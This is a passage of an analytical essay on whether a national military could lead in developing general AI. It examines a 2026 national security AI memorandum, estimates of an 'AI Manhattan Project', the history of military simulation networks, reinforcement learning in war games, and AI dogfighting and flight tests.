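The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work. It gives buying AI priority over building it. Agencies are to form close partnerships with industry so that their staff get the most advanced models "without delay", and to adapt commercial or open-source AI to their own needs. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, an agency may customise a system or develop one internally.

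That exception matters to the argument about a military lead because it allows the government to train its own model. A codebreaking agency could reasonably decide that no company should see its training data. But the exception applies only where commercial products are inadequate, and a specialised model for analysing intercepted signals could be far from general AI. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain more ambitious plans.

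Trump's memorandum gave his advisers 90 days to write a roadmap for giving every part of the national security establishment adequate access to advanced computers. The roadmap is supposed to include high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI systems. Both depend on Congress for money, as the AI Arsenal does, and no purchase of the computers had been approved by late November.

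Another instruction almost directly contradicts the idea of a military lead. Trump told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors, "closing the capability gap" between what the public and the national security workforce can use. This means an ordinary subscriber could sometimes use a better model than an intelligence analyst could at work. The gap concerns models in daily use, so it doesn't rule out a better secret model elsewhere. But it is consistent with the previous month's chip shortage, and the White House had no obvious reason to invent a weakness.

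*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist for operations at the NSA. Nguyen describes the United States as a major buyer of technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate" and would struggle to give up. He reads the memorandum as an attempt to manage this dependence by paying companies well, helping them with security, keeping several suppliers and demanding that none of them be able to disable a system in use.

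His view deserves weight because he led the adoption of AI across agencies and presumably knew more about their classified systems than outside researchers do. However, he would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme. He seems right for now, but "cannot replicate" may be too strong as a permanent judgement, because the United States could buy enough chips if Congress paid for them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the subject under President Biden, adds that the memorandum mostly continues the policy it replaced, so the reliance on companies probably reflects more than the preference of a single administration.

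### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

The purchases so far are small compared with what the American government could buy if it pursued general AI as it once pursued the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the largest training run such a project could carry out. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI chips, and spend a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak. They also assumed ample political support, so their estimate is of what would be possible and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

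Their first calculation starts from money. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) at its peak, and NASA received 0.8% at the height of Apollo. Berg and Ho use the Apollo share, which was $244 billion a year when they wrote. They assume three years of spending, of which 80% goes on hardware, and chips that give 30% more computing per dollar each year. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar at 16 bits, and they double this for 8-bit training. With 40% of the rated speed achieved over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the sum is:

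0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Because the result is proportional to spending, the Manhattan share would give half as much, about 6 × 10²⁸.

The second calculation starts from chips. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to estimate that the United States would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They say these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if used together for 100 days. That looks slightly high, since the 40% and 8-bit assumptions of the first calculation give about 1.8 × 10²⁹, which still rounds to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The headline figure is about 10,000 times their figure for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, and 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. They think normal growth would reach this scale around the end of the decade, so the project would gain about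 two years.

The chip estimate now seems cautious. Epoch AI's later count of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by the end of 2025 suggests that the United States could pass 27 million well before the end of 2027. The spending route now looks less plausible, because it needed three years of Apollo-sized budgets and by late 2026 the American government had spent nowhere near that on AI computing. A project that began in 2027 would have to rely much more on chips that companies had already bought.

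Electricity is the weakest part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculate that one site with 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could manage this because American developers had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and officials could speed up construction with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first.

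But 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho list 40% utilisation among the inputs, apparently assuming that a chip running at 40% of its rated speed draws only 40% of its rated power. A chip in a training run draws much closer to full power, which would raise the requirement towards 18 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts for an expected million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million would need roughly 25 gigawatts, or somewhat less with the more efficient chips of 2027. All the planned gas plants together would supply less than half of either figure.

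A project could avoid some of the difficulty by spreading the run over several sites. Berg and Ho deliberately chose a single site as the hardest case. They point out that time is harder to save, because some of the experiments and trial runs needed before a large increase in scale must wait for the results of others. A team that suddenly received several hundred times as much computing power as anyone had used before could not safely put all of it into one model immediately. Berg and Ho also warn that a crisis grave enough to start such a project, like a war over Taiwan, might cut off the supply of chips.

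### The Manhattan Project's budget at today's prices

The Manhattan Project has become the standard image of what a determined state can spend. At its peak its share of the economy was, however, much smaller than what technology companies now invest. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its $1.0727 trillion defence bill at 3.22% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $33.3 trillion. The Manhattan Project's peak share would then be:

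0.004 × $33.3 trillion ≈ $133 billion a year

As of the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, about 2.2% of American GDP.

| Spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for the intelligence agencies | $9 billion | White House approved it; Congress still had to in May 2026 |
| AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | Requested; not enacted by late November 2026 |
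| Manhattan Project's peak share of today's GDP | $133 billion a year | Hypothetical |
| Apollo's peak share of today's GDP | $267 billion a year | Hypothetical |
| Four companies' investment in 2026 | $725 billion | Planned |

The company figure overstates spending on AI in the United States, because it includes warehouses, offices and computers for ordinary cloud services, and the companies spend some of it abroad. But even if only half of the $725 billion went into AI in the United States, that would be 2.7 times the Manhattan figure and more than the Apollo one. The amount would be as low as $133 billion only if it made up less than a fifth of the companies' investment.

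Comparing the government with all four companies together is somewhat unfair to it, since they are rivals and do not train one model between them. On average, each spends about $180 billion. A state that spent $133 billion a year on one project would therefore be spending on a similar scale to a single large technology company, and at the Apollo level it would outspend the average one by almost half. A government could clearly afford to compete, so the "can obtain" part of premise 1 is plausible for the United States. But even with an enormous budget, it would start as one more large competitor, bidding against the others for the same chips and years behind them in buildings and experience.

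### Taking the companies' machines

A defender of the argument might reply that the state doesn't have to outbid anyone, because in an emergency it can commandeer the chips and the power. Later sections discuss the legal powers, which would have a large effect on computing if the government used them successfully. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone, with no extra electricity or spending, would give a national project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing one. They think this would bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year, which could decide who reaches advanced AI first.

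A state could indeed overtake the companies this way, and it would then be first by building, since it would direct the training run and hold the weights. But the companies would have paid for the machines, designed the sites and arranged the power, so the plan would work just as well if the military had never owned a supercomputer. Anyone who makes this reply therefore concedes that premise 1 is false as a claim about what the military has, and relies instead on the government's authority over companies.

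This also changes which governments could be first. A government can commandeer only the computing power within its reach, so commandeering helps most in countries where companies have already built an enormous amount of it. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and government supercomputers, but seizing every AI chip on their territory would not give them anything close to 27 million H100-equivalents.

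Pooling would also provide less usable computing power than the total number of chips suggests. Berg and Ho based their count on Nvidia's sales and left out the processors Google designs for itself, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Engineers would have to adapt a training program to use both kinds of chip efficiently, and they would need fast links between sites that rival companies never meant to connect. Much of the capacity also serves users, including the Pentagon's own, who would lose their AI services during the training run. The machines would be of limited use without the engineers who run them, most of whom work for the companies.

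## How military simulations work, and how an AI system learns in one

Premise 2 could be true even though premise 1 is false, because a military with fewer chips than a company might get ahead if its simulations let an AI system learn something that companies had no way to teach. But most military simulations exist to train people or compare weapons, which affects how much an AI system could learn from them.

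### Live, virtual and constructive

The American military sorts its simulations by how much of them is real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment. Breaking Defense, citing the Pentagon's glossary, gives the example of troops driving tanks and flying aircraft on a training range, which counts as a simulation because there is no real enemy. In a virtual simulation, real people sit in a simulator, such as a mock cockpit with screens for windows. In a constructive simulation, software simulates both the people and the equipment. Users can give inputs, such as an order to a battalion, but according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, they take no part in determining the outcome.

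The three kinds often mix. A pilot in a simulator may fight software-controlled aircraft while real aircraft on a range appear on the same map. Machine learning by trial and error can take millions of attempts, and no air force can fly that many sorties or keep crews in simulators for that long. An AI system therefore needs a constructive simulation, or a virtual one in which software has replaced the people.

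### SIMNET and its successors

The idea of networking simulators comes from SIMNET, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started in 1983. According to *Distributed Interactive Simulation of Combat*, a 1995 report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, SIMNET began as a gunnery trainer for tank crews and grew into a battle simulator for whole companies of tanks. Miller (2015), who managed the software team, recounts SIMNET's design from the team's point of view in *SIMNET and Beyond*.

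In SIMNET, each simulator kept the official record of one vehicle and sent messages about it to the others, with no central computer running the battle. When tank A fired at tank B, A's computer calculated the shell's path and what it hit, then sent out the result. B's computer looked up the damage in a table of probabilities and reported B's new condition to the other simulators. Each new simulator brought its own computer, so the network could grow without a bigger central computer.

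Network capacity for these messages limited how many vehicles a simulation could include. In *Dead Reckoning*, Fujimoto gives an example in which each vehicle sends 30 messages a second, each using 1,152 bits to describe the vehicle's current state. At that rate, a connection that carries a million bits per second can serve at most 29 vehicles. SIMNET's sites had telephone lines with about a tenth of that capacity.

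The solution was dead reckoning, named after the way sailors estimated their position between sightings. Each machine predicts where the other vehicles are:

predicted position = last reported position + last reported velocity × time since the report

If a tank reports that it is at the 1,000-foot mark and moving east at 50 feet per second, every other machine draws it at 1,050 feet one second later. The tank's own computer makes the same prediction and compares it with the true position. It sends a new message only when the error gets too large or, to show that the tank is still there, when about five seconds have passed. A tank driving straight ahead therefore sends one message where it would otherwise have sent 150. Miller writes that with this method, ordinary dial-up lines could handle about 100 vehicles per site.

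Two later standards grew out of SIMNET, and they treat time differently. Under Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), first published as a standard in 1993, each machine follows its own clock in real time and handles messages in the order they arrive, so two machines can receive the same two shots in opposite orders. Fujimoto and Weatherly's *HLA Time Management and DIS* explains that designers accept this because people usually can't notice errors of up to a tenth of a second.

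The High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard since 2000, can also run faster than real time. Each member of the network must request to move its clock forward, and the coordinating software grants the request only when every member that helps set the pace has made one. This keeps events in the right order and makes a run repeatable. It also means that, without a real-time clock, the network runs only as fast as its slowest pace-setting member, according to *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts and Time Constraint Equations*, by NASA engineers Crues and Dexter. A simulator with a person in the cockpit can therefore hold the whole network to real time.

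Both standards are still in use. The engineering body IEEE approved a fourth version of HLA in 2025 (SISO, *HLA 4 Approved by IEEE*, 2025). Call and Lewandowski expect the next version of DIS to be the standard's largest change in over 25 years, with smaller messages and more detailed radar and infrared (*Integrating DIS V8, Challenges and Opportunities*, 2025). But the purpose of DIS is still to let simulations interact in real time.

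These networks became very large. In 1997 a DARPA exercise put 50,000 simulated vehicles and other objects on 500 computers at seven sites, then the record for a real-time simulation. A few years later, Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ways for the American services to fight together, was simulating cities with up to hundreds of thousands of vehicles and pedestrians on linked supercomputers, according to USC Viterbi's *The Wars of the Virtual Worlds* (2004). These counts measure how many objects moved and are little evidence of how cleverly they behaved, though they are probably what people have in mind when they cite military simulation networks as an advantage. In SIMNET, just four experienced controllers could run a Soviet regiment of 450 vehicles, but they still directed the battle while the software mostly drove the vehicles and handled small manoeuvres.

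### AFSIM

The Air Force Research Laboratory develops the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), a constructive simulation. Its main users are analysts, engineers and the officials who buy weapons, according to DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre. A user places aircraft, ships or missile launchers on a map, gives each its sensors and weapons, and writes scripts for how it should react. The software then runs the scenario and calculates what each unit detects and which shots hit. An analyst can run the same air raid hundreds of times with two different radars and compare the losses. Programmers can add their own models as plug-ins. A companion program, Warlock, turns the simulation into a war game by letting people take part.

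AFSIM can run much faster than real time. A handout from Stellar Science (2022), a contractor that works on it, lists a clock setting of up to 1,000 times real time. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2022) give 10 to 100 times for a version designed for supercomputers. The lower range is the safer estimate, because the clock setting is only a maximum and crowded scenarios may run more slowly.

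The government owns AFSIM, but according to Stellar Science, a transfer agreement lets the Air Force give it directly to companies for their own research, including a classified version. Premise 2, that companies lack this training ground, is therefore partly wrong for American defence contractors. A frontier developer with Pentagon contracts could presumably ask for a copy too.

### The Sentient World Simulation

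One ambitious plan extended military simulation from tanks and radars to whole societies. *Sentient World Simulation (SWS)* (2006), a concept paper from Joint Forces Command and Alok Chaturvedi of Purdue University, proposed a "synthetic mirror of the real world" that would run continuously. Programs would collect news, opinion polls and economic reports from the internet and adjust the model to match. "Sentient" meant only that the model would sense and respond to real events in this way. Planners could then copy the simulated world, try a policy in the copy and see how the simulated people, institutions and governments reacted.

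LittleSis' *Influenced by Synthetic Environment for Analysis and Simulation (SEAS)* reproduces part of a 2007 article on the project's progress from The Register, a technology news site. Chaturvedi wanted one simulated person for every person on Earth. At the time, the underlying software, SEAS, covered 62 countries, with one composite person for every 100 real people.

Joint Forces Command used a prototype, version 0.5, in Urban Resolve 2015, an exercise about fighting in a city (2015 was the year of the scenario, not of the exercise). Eight copies of SEAS ran at once so that users could compare plans, and one of them exchanged data with a conventional battle simulation. The models covered insurgent networks, riots and public opinion. For example, if opinion of the American side fell in one part of the city, people there became less willing to provide intelligence. The concept paper's list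 of the prototype's components includes neither web crawlers nor live news feeds, although constant updating was supposed to set the project apart.

The paper gives no evidence that the model could predict anything, because it includes no forecast that anyone later checked. It promises an environment "validated by theory", but theories of how insurgencies grow are what a test would have to check. Constant updating could also hide failure, since a model that someone corrects every day will always look roughly right about the present. A fair test would have recorded the model's predictions in advance, for example about next year's opinion polls, and later checked whether they were more accurate than a guess that nothing would change.

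Joint Forces Command sponsored a two-day war game in 2004 that ran on software from Chaturvedi's company, according to a Purdue University announcement, and Chaturvedi's CV (2016) lists a 2007 university award for commercialising SEAS. This shows that people found the software useful or promising, perhaps as a way to make officers think about civilians, but not that the simulated civilians behaved like real ones. Researchers had to program the civilians' behaviour from theories, so an AI system trained in the simulation would mostly have learned those theories, including their mistakes.

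### Learning by trial and error

Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning*, use a war game small enough to show how reinforcement learning works. A red team and a blue team start at bases on a grid of 64 squares, some of them blocked by mountains, and the first to reach the other's base wins. Blue follows fixed rules and red learns. Each turn has four steps:

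1. **State.** The simulator sends the learning program a description of the situation, here one number for each square.
2. **Action.** The program chooses one of five actions, presumably a move in one of four directions or no move.
3. **Score.** The simulator advances the game and returns the new state with a reward. A designer might give one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for the moves in between.
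4. **Update.** The program adjusts itself so that it becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to high scores.

For the last step they used a common method called deep Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate of the future reward that each action will bring and corrects it after every move:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best estimate in the new state − old estimate)

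Suppose the program estimates the value of a move to the left at 0.50. It makes the move, receives no reward, and estimates the value of its best next move at 0.80. A discount of 0.9 makes later rewards count a little less, so the 0.80 becomes 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for the move to the left is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.72 − 0.50), or 0.522. In practice, a neural network produces the estimates, and the program changes the network's weights to move its output toward the new estimate.

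At first only the final move before a victory gains value. Over many games the value spreads backwards to earlier moves, until the program can tell a good opening from a bad one. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a study of AI for combat simulations, describes three difficulties with learning this way. The program has to work out which early moves deserve credit for a late result, try actions that look bad in case they turn out to be good, and cope with situations it has never met. The method is attractive for war, where there is no list of correct moves, because nobody needs to tell the program the best move.

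The disadvantage is the number of games it needs, which makes the speed of the simulator crucial:

time needed = experience needed ÷ (number of copies × speed of each copy)

If a system needs 200 years of experience, 1,000 copies of the simulator running in real time will take 73 days to provide it. At 100 times real time, they will take under 18 hours. Researchers seldom get a training method right the first time, and in one year they could make five attempts with the slow simulator or 500 with the fast one.

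Running many copies can also take a lot of computing power. A thousand copies of the record exercise of 1997 would have needed 500,000 of that period's computers. Far fewer modern computers would be needed, but the computing power required still grows with the detail of the simulation, and detail is what military simulations are supposed to offer.

Developers can sometimes train an AI system in a simpler, faster substitute for a slow simulator, which makes owning the original less of an advantage. Mukherji and colleagues wrote the rules of their grid game in a logic program, which ran up to 1,000 times faster than the same game in AFSIM or the commercial video game StarCraft II. Systems that trained in the fast version won about as often in the other two. The game had only 64 squares, though, and a real campaign would need far more rules.

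### Software written for people

A simulator for training people has to run in real time, because a pilot can't learn from a dogfight at 100 times normal speed. Much of the computing also goes into things only people need. SIMNET's engineers worked hard to make it draw at least 15 convincing images a second for each tank window, but a learning program can receive the same information as a short list of numbers.

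Automating such software takes work too. When researchers first tried to use OpSim, a military planning tool, for reinforcement learning, it had no way for an outside program to play. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the interface the researchers had to add. It let a program read the state of the battle, give orders to chosen units and set how much time should pass before its next decision, all of which software built for AI research allows from the start.

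The simulated enemies are another weakness. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Norway's defence research institute, explains that developers usually write the behaviour of simulated aircraft by hand after interviewing experienced pilots. This takes a long time, and the result is so predictable that instructors often have to control the aircraft themselves. A learning program that fights a predictable opponent thousands of times will learn to exploit flaws in the opponent's script, which prepares it poorly for an enemy who can think.

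All of these problems can be fixed. Strand and colleagues built a system that connects military simulations to standard machine-learning tools, and two learning programs can play each other instead of a scripted opponent. A military that wanted a training ground for AI could have one within a few years, but it would have to build much of it. The idea that simulations give governments an advantage depends on that training ground already existing.

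A system can learn only what the simulation represents and rewards, and more computing power will not remove this central limit. For example, Mukherji and colleagues note that units in StarCraft II shoot automatically whenever they see an enemy, so a program cannot learn when to hold its fire. They added separate shooting actions and a supply of three bullets to their own game so that a program could learn this.

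SIMNET's designers deliberately left out details that would have added nothing to tactical training, such as a working switch for the tank simulator's bilge pump. That was sensible for soldiers, who can use real experience to fill in what the simulation omits. A program trained from scratch has only the simulation to learn from. If its score counts only destroyed enemy vehicles, it may also learn to sacrifice its whole force to destroy a few more.

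A program trained in AFSIM can surprise its designers by combining the permitted actions in ways they never considered. But it will not learn to write a contract or debug software, because AFSIM contains no contracts or software to debug. General AI has to be able to do most kinds of intellectual work, and a simulated air raid involves very little of that work.

### How companies train frontier models

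Companies start from much broader material. They first train a model to predict the next word fragment in text and computer code, using trillions of fragments. To predict well, the model has to learn a good deal about many subjects, from grammar and chemistry to how arguments work. The text also includes military history, doctrine and accounts of old battles, so a frontier model has learned a fair amount about war before anyone uses it in a simulator.

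The second stage includes reinforcement learning, which uses the same loop of state, action, score and update. Developers give the model large sets of tasks that a computer can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. For tasks without a simple test, developers use ratings from people or other models. Many tasks take place in simulated workplaces, where the model operates a browser or edits files over hundreds of steps.

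So companies have simulations of their own, and theirs run automatically and cover work that people will pay for. A defender of premise 2 has to argue that military simulations would add something to these. The obvious plan today would be to take a finished frontier model, probably supplied by a company, and train it further in a war game, which would combine the model's general knowledge with the special experience gained in the game.

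Fast simulators would also matter less in that case, because large models take time to make each decision. If a simulated commander makes a decision every ten minutes of the battle, and the model needs ten seconds for each, one copy of the game cannot run faster than 60 times real time, however fast AFSIM is.

### Planning against an opponent

The most promising idea behind premise 2 is that war games might teach long-range planning against an intelligent opponent. Unlike a method for solving a mathematics problem, a war plan that works today may fail tomorrow because the enemy has studied it. A commander may also have to commit fuel and troops days before learning whether the decision was right.

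This happened with people in a SIMNET test of a new air defence vehicle. On the first day the defenders shot down several attacking aircraft. The attacking pilots met that evening and worked out new tactics, and the next day they destroyed several air defence vehicles and some of the tanks the vehicles were protecting. The defenders changed their own tactics and regained the advantage. This went on all week until neither side could find much to improve. Two AI systems could go through millions of such rounds, and each would always face an opponent of about its own strength. The military also has resources that a company would struggle to get, including secret data on how weapons perform and experienced officers for the systems to play against.

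But it's unclear why the skill would depend on the military's version of the game. If a system is learning to plan in general, the exact range of a Russian radar hardly matters, and a company could train it on an invented war or a simulated market with competing firms. If the exact range does matter, the system is learning to fight particular enemies, which would be valuable to an air force but is far from general AI. The best reply is probably that a rich and consistent world is hard to invent, and the military has already spent decades building and correcting one. That gives it some head start, but a company with billions of dollars could catch up if war games turned out to be worth the money.

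Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They would give three copies of one frontier model the same amount of extra training, the first in a military simulation, the second in an invented strategy game and the third on ordinary scored tasks. They would then test all three on long tasks unrelated to war, such as running a simulated company against competitors for a year. If the first copy did clearly better than the third, and its lead grew with more training, the model would be learning general skills from war games. Because anyone can invent a strategy game, the first copy would also have to beat the second to support premise 2.

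## What training on military simulations and classified data has achieved

Nobody seems to have published that experiment. The nearest evidence comes from narrower projects. In the best documented of these, researchers have been teaching programs to fly fighter aircraft since 2019.

### AlphaDogfight

In 2019 DARPA chose eight teams to write programs that could win a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight between two aircraft. The contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, ended in August 2020 with a match between the best program and a human F-16 pilot. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the perspective of its organisers, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory built its simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly, and could run it much faster than real time. It also gave the teams practice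 opponents, ranging from one that only flew straight and level to one that had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

A program from Heron Systems, a small contractor, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won all five fights against the human pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

The rules suited a machine. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the scoring from the point of view of the Lockheed team. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at this rate:

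damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500, for distances from 500 to 3,000 feet

The rate was 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. There was no trigger to pull, so a program only had to point the aircraft accurately. The simulator gave it the other aircraft's exact position, speed and orientation, without the errors of a real sensor. Heron's program used this to attack head-on, which human pilots rarely try. The human pilot had displays meant to give him the same information, but he saw them through a virtual-reality headset.

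DeMay and colleagues concede that the perfect information was unrealistic. Fortune (2020) quotes Dan Javorsek, who ran the project at DARPA, as saying, "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone." Still, the result shows that trial and error in a simulator can produce tactics that beat an expert under the simulator's rules.

The training itself needed nothing that only a government owns. Lockheed's program had three networks that each specialised in one style of fighting, and a fourth that chose between them. Each specialist took up to a month to train on one rented Amazon machine with eight Nvidia chips. At Amazon's list price then, about $24 an hour, a month cost roughly $18,000. The government mainly contributed the contest, the practice opponents and the pilots who helped the team decide what to reward.

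Pope and colleagues also found that when they moved a trained program to a different type of AI chip, it sometimes lost simulated fights that it would have won on the old one. The two chips rounded numbers differently, by about one part in a million. The program adjusted its controls 50 times a second, so these tiny differences accumulated until the simulated aircraft was in a different position. The team solved the problem by rounding the program's inputs and outputs, but the differences between a real aircraft and its simulation are far larger.

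### From the simulator to the air

DARPA's larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, put similar software into the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that experimental programs could fly it. Safety pilots stay on board and can switch the program off. In December 2022, programs from this project and a related Air Force one flew the aircraft 12 times against simulated opponents, according to The Aviationist (2026). The move from simulation to a real aircraft had taken less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

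In 2023 the X-62A flew against human-piloted F-16s. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to intervene during the dogfights.

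AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the Air Force would not say who won the dogfights. According to Breaking Defense, Ryan Hefron, DARPA's manager for the programme, told reporters that the question did not capture what the tests had accomplished. That is fair, since the tests were mainly about safety. But without the results, outsiders cannot measure how much the gap between simulation and reality reduced performance. They would need an AI program's win rates in the simulator and in the air, against pilots of similar skill.

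Kohler writes that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Any new software on a fighter would have needed some of those changes, so the total is an upper limit on how many were due to the gap between simulation and real flight.

Even after these tests, the X-62A had no real sensors feeding the AI and had not faced jamming or an opponent that tried to hide, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The other aircraft presumably sent its position to the AI. DARPA planned a successor programme in which several aircraft would fight with incomplete information.

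Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, a program called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter three times. It flew the jet in long-range combat, where the opponent is out of sight, and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the last flight it faced a real Gripen D. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur learned by playing against itself. GovConExec, citing the company's website, gives a figure of more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, or about 57 years of continuous flying. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project, but Helsing, a company only a few years old, did the training.

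In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that it had returned to the X-62A to test a program for dodging missiles. It trained the program in hours on "billions of simulated missions", The Aviationist reports, then tested it in a detailed F-16 simulator and finally in the air at more than 100 test points. The company calls the transfer from simulation to flight robust, but outsiders cannot check this because it did not publish how often the program escaped in the simulator or in flight.

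The April 2026 flights addressed the biggest simplification of 2020. Over eight flights, an AI program completed 27 intercepts in which it used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to find a real T-38 jet and steered into position to attack it. Earlier tests relied on simulated target data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The release does not give the number of failed attempts. The next step is a radar, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

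It took more than five years to get from a simulator with perfect information to a fighter that intercepts a training jet using one real sensor. The work was not continuous, so a determined programme could have done it sooner. But more computing power would not have removed most of the delay, because flight testing is slow and engineers can only find out what a simulation got wrong by flying.

Lockheed uses its own simulator, Supermassive, for this work. In air combat, where military simulation has probably done the most for AI, a company therefore owns one of the main training environments that, according to premise 2, companies lack.

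### Whether the skills carried over

No published result shows any of these systems doing something useful outside air combat. Lockheed's 2020 program was limited by design, because its specialist networks could set only the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. Each network had a single hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons and so probably no more than about a million weights, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, told Kohler that every lesson from the dogfights applies to any task one could give an autonomous system. He meant lessons for engineers, such as how to test learning software safely, rather than skills the program had learned beyond dogfighting.

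Systems trained on civilian games have the same limitation. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players at StarCraft II in 2019 after an enormous amount of play against versions of itself. It could not play any other game. None of these systems started with general knowledge, so their narrowness is weak evidence against the plan discussed earlier to continue training a finished language model in a war game.

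One experiment comes close to testing that plan. SPIRAL (2025) trained a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba by having it play simple competitive games against itself. After training only on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the model improved by more than 8% on tests of mathematics and of general reasoning, although the training contained no mathematics. If the result holds for large models, competition against an intelligent opponent can teach skills that carry over to other tasks, as a defender of premise 2 hopes.

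The model was small and had not yet been through the usual later stages of training, so almost any practice at reasoning may have helped it. A frontier model would have less to gain. The result also does not suggest that the game has to come from a military, because a student could program it in an afternoon.

### Language models as commanders

Since about 2023, researchers have mostly used war games to test existing language models. COA-GPT, which the US Army Research Laboratory described in 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan an attack in a version of StarCraft II adapted for military research. The model received the mission, some military doctrine and information about the terrain, and wrote a plan within seconds. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language. GPT-4 achieved the objectives better than programs that had learned the same scenario by trial and error, but it lost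 more of its own troops.

That comparison is some evidence against premise 2. GPT-4 beat the specialists on the main measure even though only they had practised in the simulation, presumably because it had learned about tactics and planning from text. The test covered only one small scenario in a commercial game, and a plan that wastes soldiers would be a poor one in a real army. Still, GPT-4's general ability came from a company, and the simulation was used to test it.

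Other researchers have studied how language models behave when they play national leaders. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 200 national security experts, working in teams, and to several OpenAI models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed considerably on particular actions. In a study from early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games.

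Payne's games had no human teams for comparison, so they cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Such games are also difficult to use for training, because there is no record of real nuclear wars to check whether the game rewards the right things. Engineers can check air combat simulations against real flights.

Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon and would profit from larger military experiments of this kind, calls the American ones "small and disconnected". The Pentagon's own plans are more ambitious. Its January 2026 strategy sets up seven priority projects, and the third, Ender's Foundry, is for simulation. The strategy memo of the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Pentagon, says the project is meant to accelerate "AI-enabled simulation capabilities" and shorten the feedback loops between simulation and development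 and between simulation and operations.

In practice this seems to mean quickly updating the simulation with results from the field and quickly deploying what works in it. The X-62A engineers already do this on a small scale. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes how they reproduced the program's in-flight behaviour in the simulator, corrected the program and sent the new version back to the aircraft within hours. Applying the method to whole campaigns would be much harder, because a campaign can't be repeated the way a test flight can.

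Each of the seven projects has one leader who reports monthly to the Pentagon's deputy secretary and its chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Those reports are internal, and by late 2026 no results from Ender's Foundry seem to have become public. The project's stated aim is to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI, and its published description contains nothing about training a general model.

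### The simulated worlds that companies build

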